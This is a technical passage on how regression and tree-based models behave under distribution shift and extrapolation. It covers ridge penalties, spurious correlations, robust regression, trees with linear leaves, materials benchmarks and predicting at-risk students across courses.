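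The analyst can ignore the shift in one case. Under covariate shift, if the true weights are random and favour no direction, the best penalty is the same for every target. It equals the number of features divided by the number of examples, divided again by the signal-to-noise ratio (here a ratio of variances). Patil and colleagues caution that such weights are rarely realistic. Their theory also describes the penalty an analyst would choose with full knowledge of the target, but they do not offer a way to find it from source data.

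LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) give further conditions under which tuning on the source is safe in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*. They consider linear regression with unlimited source data and a target whose features vary along different directions. As the ridge penalty changes, target error is a linear function of source error if one domain's directions include all of the other's, or if the true weights lie entirely within the source's directions. Both conditions assume covariate shift, whereas the two-feature model involves concept shift. In the first version of that model, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers source accuracy and raises target accuracy.

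Covariate shift can also occur within the training data, for instance when they come from several hospitals with different patients. In *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026) argue that a single well-tuned ridge model fit to the pooled data always does better than a combination of separate ridge models fit to each cluster, if the same linear relation, with random weights, holds in every cluster and only the features differ.

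### More source data can make the target error worse

In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) derived the exact error of ridge regression when some features keep their effect in the target and the rest become uninformative. They used the penalty that is best for the source. When the features are independent and have equal variance, the result depends on q, the share of features that remain informative.

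With no training data, ridge regression predicts zero for every case and misses the part of the outcome that the stable features explain. Its squared error is q, as a fraction of the signal's variance in the source. With unlimited data, it learns every weight correctly for the source, so it captures the stable part but adds the useless contribution of the other features, for an error of 1 − q. The error moves steadily in one direction between these extremes, so more source data reduce target error only if q is above one half. If 40% of the features are stable, the error rises from 0.4 with no data to 0.6 with unlimited data.

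The pattern is more complicated when features differ in variance. A model needs more data to learn the weights of low-variance features, so if those features stop predicting, target error can fall and then rise as the training set grows. If the high-variance features stop predicting, target error can instead peak at an intermediate sample size.

These results are for squared error, where predicting zero is a reasonable baseline. In the two-feature classification model, a rule that ignores the data is right half the time, while the best rule for the source is right 67.3% of the time on the target. Source data can therefore improve classification on the target even when they make squared error worse.

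### When the penalty itself creates the reliance

In the two-feature model, the unstable feature carries information about the outcome that the stable one lacks, so even an unpenalised model uses it. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, instead studied the case where the outcome depends only on core features, and spurious features predict it only because they correlate with the core ones. For example, a blue background helps predict that a picture shows a boat only because boats tend to be on water.

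A small calculation shows the mechanism. Take one core and one spurious feature, both with unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, and let the outcome equal the core feature plus independent noise. With unlimited data, the ridge weights are

core weight = (1 + λ − 0.64) / ((1 + λ)² − 0.64)

spurious weight = 0.8λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.64)

Without a penalty, the spurious weight is zero. At λ = 1, the core weight is 0.40 and the spurious weight is 0.24. Because the penalty is on squared weights, spreading weight across two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. The spurious weight peaks at λ = 0.6 and then shrinks, but its ratio to the core weight keeps rising towards 0.8.

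Bombari and Mondelli proved a general version for data with many features. On average, unpenalised regression does not rely on the spurious features. If there are enough examples per feature and the core features are uncorrelated with one another, the penalty that minimises source error lies in a range where reliance on the spurious features is positive and still grows with the penalty. Tuning the penalty for source accuracy therefore produces a model that depends partly on the background.

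They also examined models that first pass the data through a very large number of random nonlinear features. Such a model behaves like ridge regression with a positive penalty even if the analyst sets none, so it learns spurious correlations that ordinary unpenalised regression avoids. Their theory does not cover trees.

### Regularisation as protection against perturbations

Regularised models are nonetheless robust in a precise sense. In *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) considered how to minimise the worst-case loss over every population within a distance ε of the training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, credits their work as the first to connect such worst-case optimisation with regularisation in statistical learning.

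The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one population into another. If examples can change their features but keep their outcomes, the worst-case loss is exactly

average training loss + ε × ‖β‖\*

where β is the vector of weights and ‖·‖\* is the dual of the norm that measures movement. Ordinary straight-line distance is its own dual, so the penalty is the length of the weight vector. If the size of a move is instead the largest change in any single feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso.

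The logistic loss rises by at most one unit for each unit the weighted total moves in the wrong direction. Moving an example a distance δ changes that total by at most δ × ‖β‖\*. An average movement of ε can therefore raise the average loss by at most ε × ‖β‖\*, and an adversary can get arbitrarily close to this limit by moving a few examples very far. Robustness to a given average movement differs from robustness to moving every example by a small fixed amount. The 2019 review notes that the two coincide for classification only under a condition on how separable the classes are.

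Ridge uses the squared length, but every ridge solution also solves the unsquared problem for some ε, so it has the same interpretation with a different radius. The formula treats the recorded outcomes as exact, which Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider untenable in most applications. If the formula also lets outcomes change, subject to a penalty, it gains a term that standard regularised logistic regression lacks.

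In the two-feature model, this guarantee helps little against an unstable feature. With features in units of noise, the target in the first version lies at a distance of exactly 2 from the source, because the unstable feature moves by 2 in every case, so ε must be at least 2 to cover it. But once ε exceeds √5/2, or about 1.12, setting every weight to zero minimizes the worst-case loss. For any smaller ε, the weights stay in the ratio 1 : 2, and target accuracy remains 67.3%. Scaling the features to unit variance does not remove the problem, because the distance is then 0.89 and the weights are all zero once ε exceeds 0.57.

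The guarantee is too pessimistic here because it covers movement in every direction, including changes to the stable feature that never happen. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) made a related criticism of regularisation, which spreads weight among the features in a generic way that does not suit the task. Their method trains a linear classifier on the assumption that an adversary will delete up to K features from each example, choosing those that most support the right answer. In a test with 20 features, they deleted the most informative one from a growing share of the test cases. The error of a standard linear support vector machine rose, while their method's error stayed roughly constant.

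This works if the strongest features are the ones at risk. In the second version of the two-feature model, the adversary would mostly delete the stable feature, so training would guard against losing the wrong feature. Deletion also differs from the shift in the model, where the unstable feature turns into noise. If that feature instead became exactly zero for every target case, any linear rule with a positive weight on the stable feature would score 84.1%.

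Sutton and colleagues found another way a strong feature does harm. They simulated ten weak features that together determined the probability of the outcome, and added one strong feature that was nearly a multiple of their sum. Regularised logistic regression came to depend on the strong feature and performed much worse when that feature was missing, even though the weak features contained the same information. They proposed training separate models on different groups of features and averaging them, so that strong features could not crowd out weak ones. In the two-feature model, this would change nothing if the analyst added the models' log-odds. Each feature's noise is independent, so logistic regression gives the features weights of 2 and 4 whether it fits them together or separately.

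### How trees come to depend on the strongest feature

A decision tree chooses each split for its immediate benefit. In the first version of the two-feature model, the best first split is on the unstable feature at zero. If the tree uses the common Gini criterion, which measures how mixed the outcomes are in each group, the best second split in each half is also on the unstable feature, at about −0.4 and 0.4. The stable feature becomes clearly more useful only in the uncertain band between those two values.

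A small tree could follow the stable feature's sign inside that band and the unstable feature's sign outside it. Such a tree scores 98.4% on the source, slightly more than the equal-weight linear rule (98.3%), but only 60.6% on the target, where the linear rule scores 76.0%. The two rules are almost indistinguishable on source data because the features usually agree there. On the target the features often disagree, and the tree follows the stable feature in only 31% of cases.

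Boosting can concentrate on the strongest feature for many rounds. Suppose that each tree makes one split at zero, training minimises squared error, and each round adds a tenth of the new tree's output. The first 17 trees then split on the unstable feature, because it still explains more of the remaining error than the stable one, and the 18th splits on the stable feature. If training continues until the training error stops falling, the contributions settle at 0.89 for the unstable feature and 0.11 for the stable one, so the unstable feature always determines the prediction. Boosting libraries choose their own cut points, so they can approach the best rule for the source distribution, which is 98.7% accurate there but only 67.3% accurate on the target.

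Feature sampling in a random forest works against this concentration. In a forest of single-split trees that see one feature each, half the trees must use the stable feature. However, the forest's predicted classes do not change. Trees that use the unstable feature give a probability of 97.7% or 2.3%, and those that use the stable one give 84.1% or 15.9%. When they disagree, the average falls on the same side of 50% as the more extreme probability, so accuracy remains 97.7% on the source and 50% on the target. The ranking of cases improves, because the stable feature now separates cases that the unstable one puts in the same group. The AUC rises from 0.977 to 0.992 on the source and from 0.50 to 0.67 on the target.

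Sampling features can matter more in deeper forests. *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* (Liu and Mazumder, 2024) compares random forests with bagging, which also averages trees grown on random resamples but considers every feature at each split. In one simulation, the outcome rose steadily with one feature and dropped by 1 when a second feature was between 0.60 and 0.65. Isolating that band takes two splits, and greedy trees tend to miss it because splitting on the first feature gives larger immediate gains. A forest that considered half the features at each split had a test error of 0.029, compared with 0.046 for bagging.

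The simulation used training and test data from the same population, so it shows only that sampling features at each split gives weaker features more influence. As with the ridge penalty, whether this helps on the target depends on which features are stable. Analysts also normally tune the share of features considered at each split for source accuracy.

Trees can also exploit interactions, which are combinations of features that predict the outcome when the separate features do not. Suppose a stable yes-or-no feature agrees with the outcome in 80% of cases in both domains. Two other yes-or-no features are each yes half the time, and neither predicts the outcome on its own. Whether they have the same value predicts the outcome correctly in 90% of source cases but is unrelated to it in the target. A linear model without an interaction term gives these two features zero weight and scores 80%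 in each domain. A tree ensemble that finds the combination scores 90% on the source and 50% on the target.

This is the clearest case for a linear model, which is protected because it cannot represent the interaction. That protection is accidental, since the ensemble would keep its 10-point lead if the interaction held in both domains. Greedy trees may also fail to find the interaction, because neither feature helps until the tree has split on the other. A tree that stops when no single split improves the fit would miss it, but a fully grown tree would usually find it.

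### What data from a second population add

A common correction for covariate shift gives more weight to the source examples that most resemble target cases. *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference* (2025) explains why this does little for a standard forest trained on plenty of independent data. If the average outcome changes smoothly with the features, the leaves become so small that all the examples in a leaf get nearly the same weight, and the prediction barely changes. A linear model of the wrong form can gain from reweighting, because it can't fit well everywhere and the weights can improve its fit where target cases are common. Neither kind of model gains in the two-feature example, because reweighting changes how often each combination of features appears but not the outcomes that go with it. The best rule for the reweighted data is still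 the one that scores 67.3% on the target.

An analyst can identify the unstable feature using labelled data from a second population. Suppose the feature is pure noise in that population, and the analyst looks for the rule with the best worst-case accuracy across the source and second populations. No rule can exceed 84.1% accuracy in the second population, and the stable feature alone achieves 84.1% in both, so no other rule has better worst-case accuracy.

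*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) adapts random forests to this goal. The simplest method grows the trees as usual, then resets the values in the leaves to minimise the largest error across the training populations. Others change the splits as well. In a simulation with three populations, the average squared distance from the ideal worst-case prediction was 2.25 for the adapted forest and 6.97 for an ordinary one.

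Their guarantee covers any target that is a mixture of the training populations. It does not cover a target where the unstable feature reverses direction if no training population shows that reversal. In the two-feature model, the stable-only rule would still score 84.1% on such a target, but the analyst could not know this from the guarantee.

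## Predictions beyond the range of the training data

In the two-feature example, models failed because a feature stopped predicting the outcome. They can also fail under covariate shift, if new cases have feature values above or below any in the training data. Predicting such cases is called extrapolation, and predicting cases that lie among the training data is called interpolation. A linear model extrapolates by continuing its slope, while a standard tree ensemble predicts a constant.

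### Why trees level off

Suppose y = 2x, with no noise, and the training data are 101 cases at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10. A regression tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases that fall in the same leaf as the new case. Each split in the tree tests whether x is below some threshold. A threshold above 10 would put every training case on the same side, so the training procedure never chooses one. The highest threshold it can choose lies between the last two cases, at about 9.95.

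Every x above the highest threshold falls on the same side of every split and ends up in the same leaf. In a fully grown tree, that leaf holds only the case at x = 10, so the tree predicts 20 for x = 10, x = 15 and x = 1,000. If each leaf must hold at least five cases, the last leaf holds those from x = 9.6 to x = 10 and the prediction is 19.6.

Tree ensembles also predict a constant beyond the range of the training data. Each tree in a random forest is constant beyond its own highest threshold, so their average is constant beyond the highest threshold in the forest. Some resamples omit the case at x = 10, which lowers the forest's prediction slightly, to about 19.9. A boosted model adds the trees' predictions instead of averaging them, and a sum of constants is also constant.

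At x = 15, a linear regression predicts 30 and the tree predicts 20. If the trend continues, the linear regression is correct. If y instead stops growing at 20, as a crop might when a field gets more fertiliser, the tree is correct. The training data are identical in both cases, so an analyst cannot use source accuracy to decide which model to trust at x = 15. Ecologists face the same choice when they predict where a species could live in an unfamiliar climate.

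When some features fall outside their training range, a tree's prediction can still vary with the others. But a forest's prediction cannot exceed the highest training outcome or fall below the lowest, because it is a weighted average of the training outcomes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1 (Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu, 2019, *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*).

Unlike random forests, boosted trees can predict values outside the range of the training targets. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ and the training data include only cases where the sum is below 10. Boosted trees with one split each learn a separate step function for each feature and add them up. At x₁ = x₂ = 8 they predict about 16, which is correct, while a forest cannot predict more than 10.

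Extrapolation matters less when the model only predicts one of two classes. As a feature grows, logistic regression's probability approaches 0 or 1, while a tree's stays at the share of positive training examples in its last leaf. If both probabilities are on the same side of 50%, the two models predict the same class. Most tests of extrapolation therefore use numerical outcomes and measure the size of the errors.

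### One-feature lines against black-box models

In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (2022, published in *Digital Discovery* in 2023), Muckley, Saal and colleagues compared very simple linear models with random forests and neural networks on nine datasets of 158 to 4,175 cases. Six datasets concerned materials and molecules, with outcomes such as melting temperature and concrete strength. The other three covered fish weight, aircraft wing noise and the number of rings in abalone shells.

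To test extrapolation, the researchers grouped the cases in each dataset into three to ten clusters with similar features. They assigned whole clusters at random to a training, validation or test set, and repeated this ten times per dataset. To test interpolation, they split the cases at random instead.

Each linear model fitted a straight line to a single feature, which a random search constructed from the original ones. The search raised the original features to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied two to five of the results together. It tried 500,000 such products for each split and kept the one that correlated best with the outcome in the validation set. One of the best features for concrete was the square root of the cement content times the fourth root of the age, divided by powers of the water and fine aggregate. The model was therefore nonlinear in the original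 features.

The table gives the median error as a fraction of the standard deviation of the test outcomes.

| Test | Linear model | Black-box models | Share of comparisons won by black-box models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
| Extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% |

The linear models' error was twice that of the black-box models in interpolation but only about 5% higher in extrapolation. The black-box models lost more accuracy, as the largest-gap claim predicts, but were still more accurate in most of the extrapolation tests. The linear models were more accurate in about 40% of them, including nearly all of those on fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules. For each of these, the search had found features that correlated very strongly with the outcome (r² above 0.85).

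The linear models also had an advantage over the black-box models in the extrapolation tests. Their validation set came from different clusters than the training set, so the search favoured formulas that also predicted well in a second population. The forests and networks used the original features and default settings, and learned only from the training clusters. When Muckley and colleagues added the constructed feature to these models' inputs, their extrapolation improved or stayed the same in most cases.

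These results also pool forests with neural networks, so the 60% is not a win rate for trees. A test cluster can also lie within the training range. For example, if the training clusters cover low and high temperatures and the test cluster covers medium ones, a tree has thresholds on both sides of the test cases.

### Ships and weather in Wild-Tab

Kolesnikov (2023), in *Wild-Tab*, tested neural networks and boosted trees on three large regression tasks. Two are to predict a cargo ship's power use, one with simulated data and one with real sensor readings. In both, the target data differ from the source data in wind speed and date. The third is to predict air temperature in different climates and at a later time. The table shows mean absolute errors, in kilowatts for the ships and degrees Celsius for the weather.

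| Task | Model | Source error | Target error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ship | Neural network | 798 | 1,022 | 224 |
| Simulated ship | CatBoost | 912 | 1,168 | 256 |
| Simulated ship | XGBoost | 915 | 1,461 | 546 |
| Real ship | Neural network | 619 | 2,253 | 1,634 |
| Real ship | CatBoost | 869 | 1,719 | 850 |
| Real ship | XGBoost | 998 | 2,035 | 1,037 |
| Weather | Neural network | 1.29 | 1.80 | 0.51 |
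| Weather | CatBoost | 1.56 | 1.87 | 0.31 |
| Weather | XGBoost | 1.48 | 1.83 | 0.35 |

Kolesnikov suggests that the trees did no better than the network because they cannot extrapolate. The figures give this explanation little support, because the trees already trailed the network on source data, and their errors grew less than the network's on two of the three tasks. On the real ship data, both tree ensembles beat the network on the target. XGBoost's lead is uncertain because the network's error varied by about 376 kilowatts between runs, but CatBoost led by 534 kilowatts. Wild-Tab did not include a linear model, so it doesn't show how one would have compared with the trees.

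The choice of settings can also change the benchmark results considerably. The network's figures in the table come from the settings that did best on source validation data. When Kolesnikov instead chose settings using validation data from a shifted population, the network's target error on the real ship data fell from 2,253 to 1,576, while its source error rose from 619 to 996. Target error also fell and source error rose on the other two tasks.

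### Searching for extreme materials

Materials scientists often want to find a substance that is stronger or more stable than any in their data. *Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) simulated this search by holding out the 5% of materials with the highest values of a property and training on the rest. It compared ridge regression with two specialised neural networks, CrabNet and MODNet, on 12 such tasks.

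CrabNet had a lower error than ridge on all 12 tasks. Ridge beat MODNet on the six tasks from the AFLOW database but had the highest error of the three models on the other six. On one of those six, predicting resistance to compression, ridge's average error was 151 gigapascals, compared with 58 for CrabNet. Ridge was better at ranking. The researchers mixed extreme materials with ordinary ones and checked how many of the true top 30% each model placed in its own top 30%. Ridge found more of them than CrabNet on eight tasks, including the one on compression.

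A linear model can predict values above the training range, but ridge regression did not do so for the two properties that Segal and colleagues plotted. Two likely reasons are its penalty on large weights and the way they split the data, which was by outcome. Suppose that y = 2x plus noise, and the analyst removes every case with y above 18 from the training data. Among cases with x = 8.5, where y averages 17, this removes those that noise pushed above 18. The rest average less than 17, which makes the fitted line too flat. Splitting by outcome therefore puts even a correctly specified linear model at a disadvantage, because it changes the relation between x and y in the training data.

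Segal and colleagues also tested a random forest on four properties of molecules. For two of them, it had a lower error than a simple neural network with the same features, even though its predictions could not exceed the highest training value. The network could in principle predict higher values but rarely did.

Many tests that appear to require extrapolation only require interpolation. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests that each left one group of materials out of the training data, such as all those containing a particular element. XGBoost explained over 95% of the variance in formation energy, the change in energy when a material forms from its elements, on 68% of the tests that left out an element. Most of the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. In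 the test that left out the fifth row of the periodic table, for example, 93% of the materials lay in such regions. An element absent from the training data can still be similar in size and electronegativity to elements that are present, and the trees split on such properties.

The hardest tests left hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen out of the training data. A random forest ranked first or second on these tests, although its source accuracy was among the lowest. When the researchers trained XGBoost without fluorine, its error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of boosting and then rose, while its source error kept falling. An analyst who chose the number of rounds by source error would have trained for too long. These tests had no linear model either.

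### Trees with lines in their leaves

Some hybrid models use trees to capture irregular patterns inside the training range and a linear trend to predict outside it. The most direct way is to fit a small linear regression in each leaf. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) does this in a forest so that predictions follow the trend of the nearest data. It also partly randomises the split thresholds to make the predictions smoother.

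The slope in the last leaf comes from only a few cases, however. In the y = 2x example, add noise with a standard deviation of 1 and suppose the last leaf holds the 11 cases from x = 9 to x = 10. The standard error of a fitted line at a point x₀ is

√(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / S)

where n is the number of cases, x̄ is their average x, and S is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. For the last leaf, n = 11, x̄ = 9.5 and S = 1.1, so the standard error at x = 15 is about 5.3. For a line fitted to all 101 cases it is 0.36. An ordinary constant leaf would predict about 19 and miss the true value of 30 by 11. The linear leaf is a clear improvement if the trend continues, but much less reliable than a single line through all the data.

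*Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) describes large extrapolation errors as a common problem of trees with linear leaves, and its method limits how far predictions can be from the midpoint of the training outcomes' range. The original limit is 1.5 times the distance from the midpoint to either extreme. In the noiseless example, the outcomes run from 0 to 20, so the midpoint is 10 and the model can predict at most 25.

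In a later forest of these trees, described in *A Powerful Random Forest Featuring Linear Extensions (RaFFLE)*, Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2025) set a stricter limit. They confine each tree's predictions to the range of the training outcomes, so their forest would predict at most 20. They call this option safer and found that it generally worked best. On 136 regression datasets, RaFFLE was more accurate overall than ordinary random forests, XGBoost, lasso and ridge. But in ordinary tests like these, few outcomes lie beyond the training range, so the limit barely reduces accuracy. The result shows that linear leaves can improve interpolation. *Gradient Boosting With Piece-Wise Linear Regression Trees* (2018) also shows this, using linear leaves to make boosting converge faster.

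*Local Linear Forests* (2018) keeps the ordinary forest but changes how it combines the training outcomes. To predict at a point x₀, the forest gives each training case a weight wᵢ according to how often it shares a leaf with x₀. An ordinary forest predicts the weighted average of the outcomes. A local linear forest instead chooses a level μ and a slope θ to minimise

Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − μ − θ(xᵢ − x₀))² + λθ²

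and predicts μ. With a very large λ the slope is zero and the prediction is the ordinary forest's. With a small λ the forest extends a line through the cases nearest the edge, with the same uncertainty as a linear leaf. *Using Forests in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) notes that this adjustment makes the forest converge faster than an ordinary one when the true relation is smooth. *Progression* (2024) adapts the idea to extrapolation by transforming the data first and then fitting a local line for the median outcome.

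Another hybrid, in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024), uses trees to set the parameters of a forecasting model instead of to predict the outcome. If the trees set growth at 5% a period and the last value was 20, the forecasts are 21, then 22.05, and so on beyond the training range, even though the growth rate stays within the range the trees learned. The model in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) puts a Gaussian process in each leaf, which can follow a local trend and gives more uncertain predictions as a case moves away from the training data. An analyst can use this uncertainty to see where the model has little evidence, but not to determine whether the trend continues.

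### A linear fit followed by a forest

Zhang and colleagues fit a lasso, train a random forest on its errors, and add the two predictions. Beyond its last threshold, the forest adds only a constant, so the combined prediction follows the lasso's slope. This slope is much steadier than one fitted within a single leaf because it is estimated from all the training data.

The hybrid can also be wrong when the training data show the trend ending. Suppose y is 2x up to x = 5 and 10 from there on, and the training cases are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The best single line is y = 2.5 + x. At x = 10 it predicts 12.5, so the forest learns a correction of −2.5. At x = 15 the line predicts 17.5 and the forest still subtracts 2.5, so the hybrid predicts 15, but the true value is 10. An ordinary tree correctly predicts 10, as does a tree with linear leaves, because the slope in its last leaf is zero.

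Zhang and colleagues tested their hybrid on simulated data, the strengths of 1,030 concrete mixes, and corn yields in Iowa. The simulations shifted one feature towards higher values while keeping its linear effect on the outcome. The hybrid had a lower error than the forest in every scenario. It also had a lower error than the lasso except in the purely linear scenarios, where the two were close. For concrete, they trained on mixes with a low ratio of cement to water and tested on mixes with a high one, or split the data by strength. The hybrid again beat the forest in interpolation and, by a wide margin, in extrapolation.

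A forest cannot forecast a yield above the highest in its training data, which is a problem for corn because better varieties and farming methods have raised yields over the decades. The forest's error in forecasting 2015 yields was slightly more than 10% higher than that of ordinary linear regression. The hybrid improved on the forest here too.

In all these tests, the analyst chose the lasso penalty by cross-validation on the training data. If the penalty is large enough, the lasso predicts a constant and the hybrid becomes an ordinary forest. How much of a trend the hybrid assigns to the line determines its predictions outside the training range, but cross-validation may give little guidance on this choice because a line and a forest can often fit the same trend almost equally well within that range.

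In *Data-Driven Delta Machine Learning Models for Improved Extrapolation*, Birchall, Chang and colleagues held out the strongest 20% of a set of aluminium alloys. A neural network was the most accurate model on the weaker alloys, but a model that used a linear regression followed by a random forest was more accurate on the strongest ones.

*A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction of materials properties* (Li, DeCost and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test. Models trained on the 2018 release of the Materials Project, a database of computed properties, predicted the formation energy of 5,539 metal alloys that were new in the 2021 release. The "linear forest" is a ridge regression followed by a random forest trained on its errors, and ALIGNN is a neural network that takes the crystal structure as input. The table gives root mean square errors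 in electronvolts per atom.

| Model | Held-out 2018 materials | New alloys | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN | 0.052 | 0.747 | 14.4 |
| XGBoost | 0.137 | 0.537 | 3.9 |
| Random forest | 0.165 | 0.879 | 5.3 |
| Linear forest | 0.179 | 0.606 | 3.4 |

The linear forest had the highest error on the 2018 materials but beat both the random forest and ALIGNN on the new alloys. Its advantage over the random forest came from features whose values in the new alloys were far outside the training range. When Li, DeCost and colleagues removed these features, the linear forest did no better than the random forest.

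XGBoost did better still, without a linear component. Formation energies reached only 1.6 among the alloys in the 2018 data and 4.4 among the new ones, but XGBoost's training data also included other materials from 2018 that reached 4.4. When the researchers trained the models only on the 2018 alloys, XGBoost and the linear forest did only about as well as the random forest.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, trained a support vector regression on the 2018 alloys, using features from neural networks that had already learned from another large collection of structures. On new alloys with formation energies above the training range, its error was 0.881, compared with 2.262 for the same type of regression on standard chemical features and 2.778 for a neural network trained further on the alloys.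 A simple regression model was therefore not enough by itself, and most of the gain came from better features.

Their method also did well on layered compounds with energies outside the training range, where its error was 0.205, compared with 0.378 for the neural network. In a separate test on unfamiliar host structures, it made unusually large errors on graphite-based compounds. Graphite was the only electrically neutral host in the data, and its bonding differs from that of the ionic hosts that dominated the training set, so the trends the model learned from those hosts did not apply to it.

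## Student outcomes in another course or under changed grading

Universities use predictive models to find students who may fail while there is still time to help them, and many hope to reuse one model across courses. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues, 2026) tested such reuse in three computer science courses at two German universities. University A taught TCS-A, on theoretical computer science (137 participants), and Logic-A (104). University B taught Logic-B (148), which covers the same subject as Logic-A.

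The researchers counted students as at risk if their exam grade was 3.7 or worse, meaning they failed or barely passed. The at-risk rate was 62% in TCS-A, 56% in Logic-A and 14% in Logic-B. The features came from logs of the students' work, such as how often they submitted exercises, how long before the deadline they started, and their marks on paper assignments. For each week of the term, the researchers summarised the data collected up to then and trained an elastic net, a random forest and XGBoost. They concluded that the random forest had the highest in-sample accuracy but the elastic net generalised more robustly.

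### What the in-sample scores measure

For models trained on Logic-A, the in-sample AUC over the term was 0.73 to 0.81 for elastic net, 0.94 to 1.00 for the random forest and 0.77 to 0.99 for XGBoost. These are scores on the training examples. The supplement explains that, because the courses were small, the researchers chose each model's settings by cross-validation and then trained and scored the final model on the whole course. The fall from these scores to those in another course therefore combines two gaps:

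training AUC − target AUC = train-test gap + shift gap

A random forest's training AUC is a poor guide to its source accuracy. Each student's outcome is used to train about 63% of the trees on average, so the AUC can come close to 1 even if the features are pure noise. In *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting*, a forest had an AUC of 0.94 on its training sample but 0.60 when each patient's score came only from trees that were not trained on that patient. Both AUCs are for the same population. *Storms prediction* (2008) reports a similar drop and warns that training scores can mislead a comparison with logistic regression.

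A forest with a perfect training score can still do well on held-out examples. In *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), a forest had a perfect F1 on its training examples and 0.95 on held-out ones, where logistic regression scored 0.80.

Suppose the forest scores 0.97 on its training students, 0.72 on new Logic-A students and 0.67 on another course, while elastic net scores 0.77, 0.72 and 0.67. The forest's total drop is 0.30 and elastic net's is 0.10, but both have a shift gap of 0.05. The published figures fit this case, so they do not show that the forest had the larger shift gap. They also do not show whether the forest would have beaten elastic net on new Logic-A students, which a rank reversal would require. Schwerter and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of separate test sets may partly explain the large drops. Their cross-validation AUCs would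 have given a usable, if slightly optimistic, estimate of source accuracy.

### AUC in the other courses

The target scores do not have this problem, because those students were not in the training data. The table gives the range of AUCs over the term.

| Training course | Model | Target course | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-A | Elastic net | TCS-A | 0.70–0.80 in weeks 1–4, 0.53–0.55 mid-term, 0.71–0.73 late |
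| Logic-A | Elastic net | Logic-B | 0.50–0.64 |
| TCS-A | Elastic net | Logic-A | 0.63–0.77 |
| TCS-A | Elastic net | Logic-B | 0.63–0.78 |
| Logic-B | Elastic net | TCS-A | 0.66–0.74 |
| Logic-B | Elastic net | Logic-A | 0.61–0.71 |
| Any of the three | Random forest, XGBoost | Another course | about 0.58–0.75 |

Elastic net's advantage in AUC is modest. Its scores range from 0.50 to 0.80, more widely than the tree ensembles' scores. It did best when transferred from Logic-A to TCS-A in the first four weeks, when a warning is most useful. The estimates are also imprecise. Logic-B had only about 21 at-risk students, so an AUC of 0.65 there has a standard error of about 0.07.

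Differences in at-risk rates do not explain the poor rankings. Elastic net fell to 0.53–0.55 when transferred between two courses at the same university, where 56% and 62% of students were at risk. Yet the model trained on TCS-A, where 62% were at risk, ranked Logic-B students better than the model trained on Logic-A did.

A more likely cause is that the same behaviour meant different things in different courses. University A gave bonus marks for exercises, while University B required a minimum number of points to sit the exam. University B's instructor reported that students tended to stop submitting exercises once they had enough points. Logic-B also hosted its slides and forum on another site, so the researchers had no click counts for them, although slide clicks were among the features that elastic net used most consistently in Logic-A. Elastic net selected the same feature in the same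 week in all three courses in only three instances.

Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, predicted whether first-year students at four US universities would return the following autumn. They trained on earlier intakes and tested on students who entered in autumn 2019. They compared ridge logistic regression trained at another university with a version trained locally, using the same test students for both. Using the outside model changed the AUC by between −0.094 and +0.019, with an average loss of about 0.03, and only three of the 12 differences were statistically significant. Return rates ranged from 57% to 98%, so models can rank students well despite large differences in these rates.

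Gardner and colleagues found that logistic regression performed best across their methods of transferring models, and that LightGBM's results were otherwise consistent with those of logistic regression. This favours the linear model, but it is not evidence that the models' ranking reversed under transfer, because they do not describe LightGBM as the better model at the university where it was trained.

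### A threshold from a course with more at-risk students

A university usually decides whom to help by flagging every student whose predicted risk is above a threshold. The threshold can fail in another course even if the model ranks students equally well there. Suppose a model ranks students by engagement, and two courses differ only by label shift, with an at-risk rate of 56% in the source course and 14% in the target course.

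| Engagement | Share of at-risk students | Share of other students | Chance of being at risk, source | Chance of being at risk, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% | 79% | 33% |
| Medium | 30% | 20% | 66% | 20% |
| High | 10% | 60% | 18% | 3% |

The AUC is 0.78 in both courses. A threshold of 50% on the source probabilities flags students with low or medium engagement. In a source class of 1,000, it flags 680 students, of whom 504 (74%) are at risk. In a target class of 1,000, it flags 470, of whom 126 (27%) are at risk. Accuracy falls from 77% in the source class to 64% in the target class, where flagging nobody would be 86% accurate.

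Label shift alone does not change the share of each outcome group that the threshold flags, which is 90% of at-risk students and 40% of the others in both courses. But Schwerter and colleagues found that their transferred forests and XGBoost models often put all or nearly all students in one class, which differences in the at-risk rate alone cannot produce.

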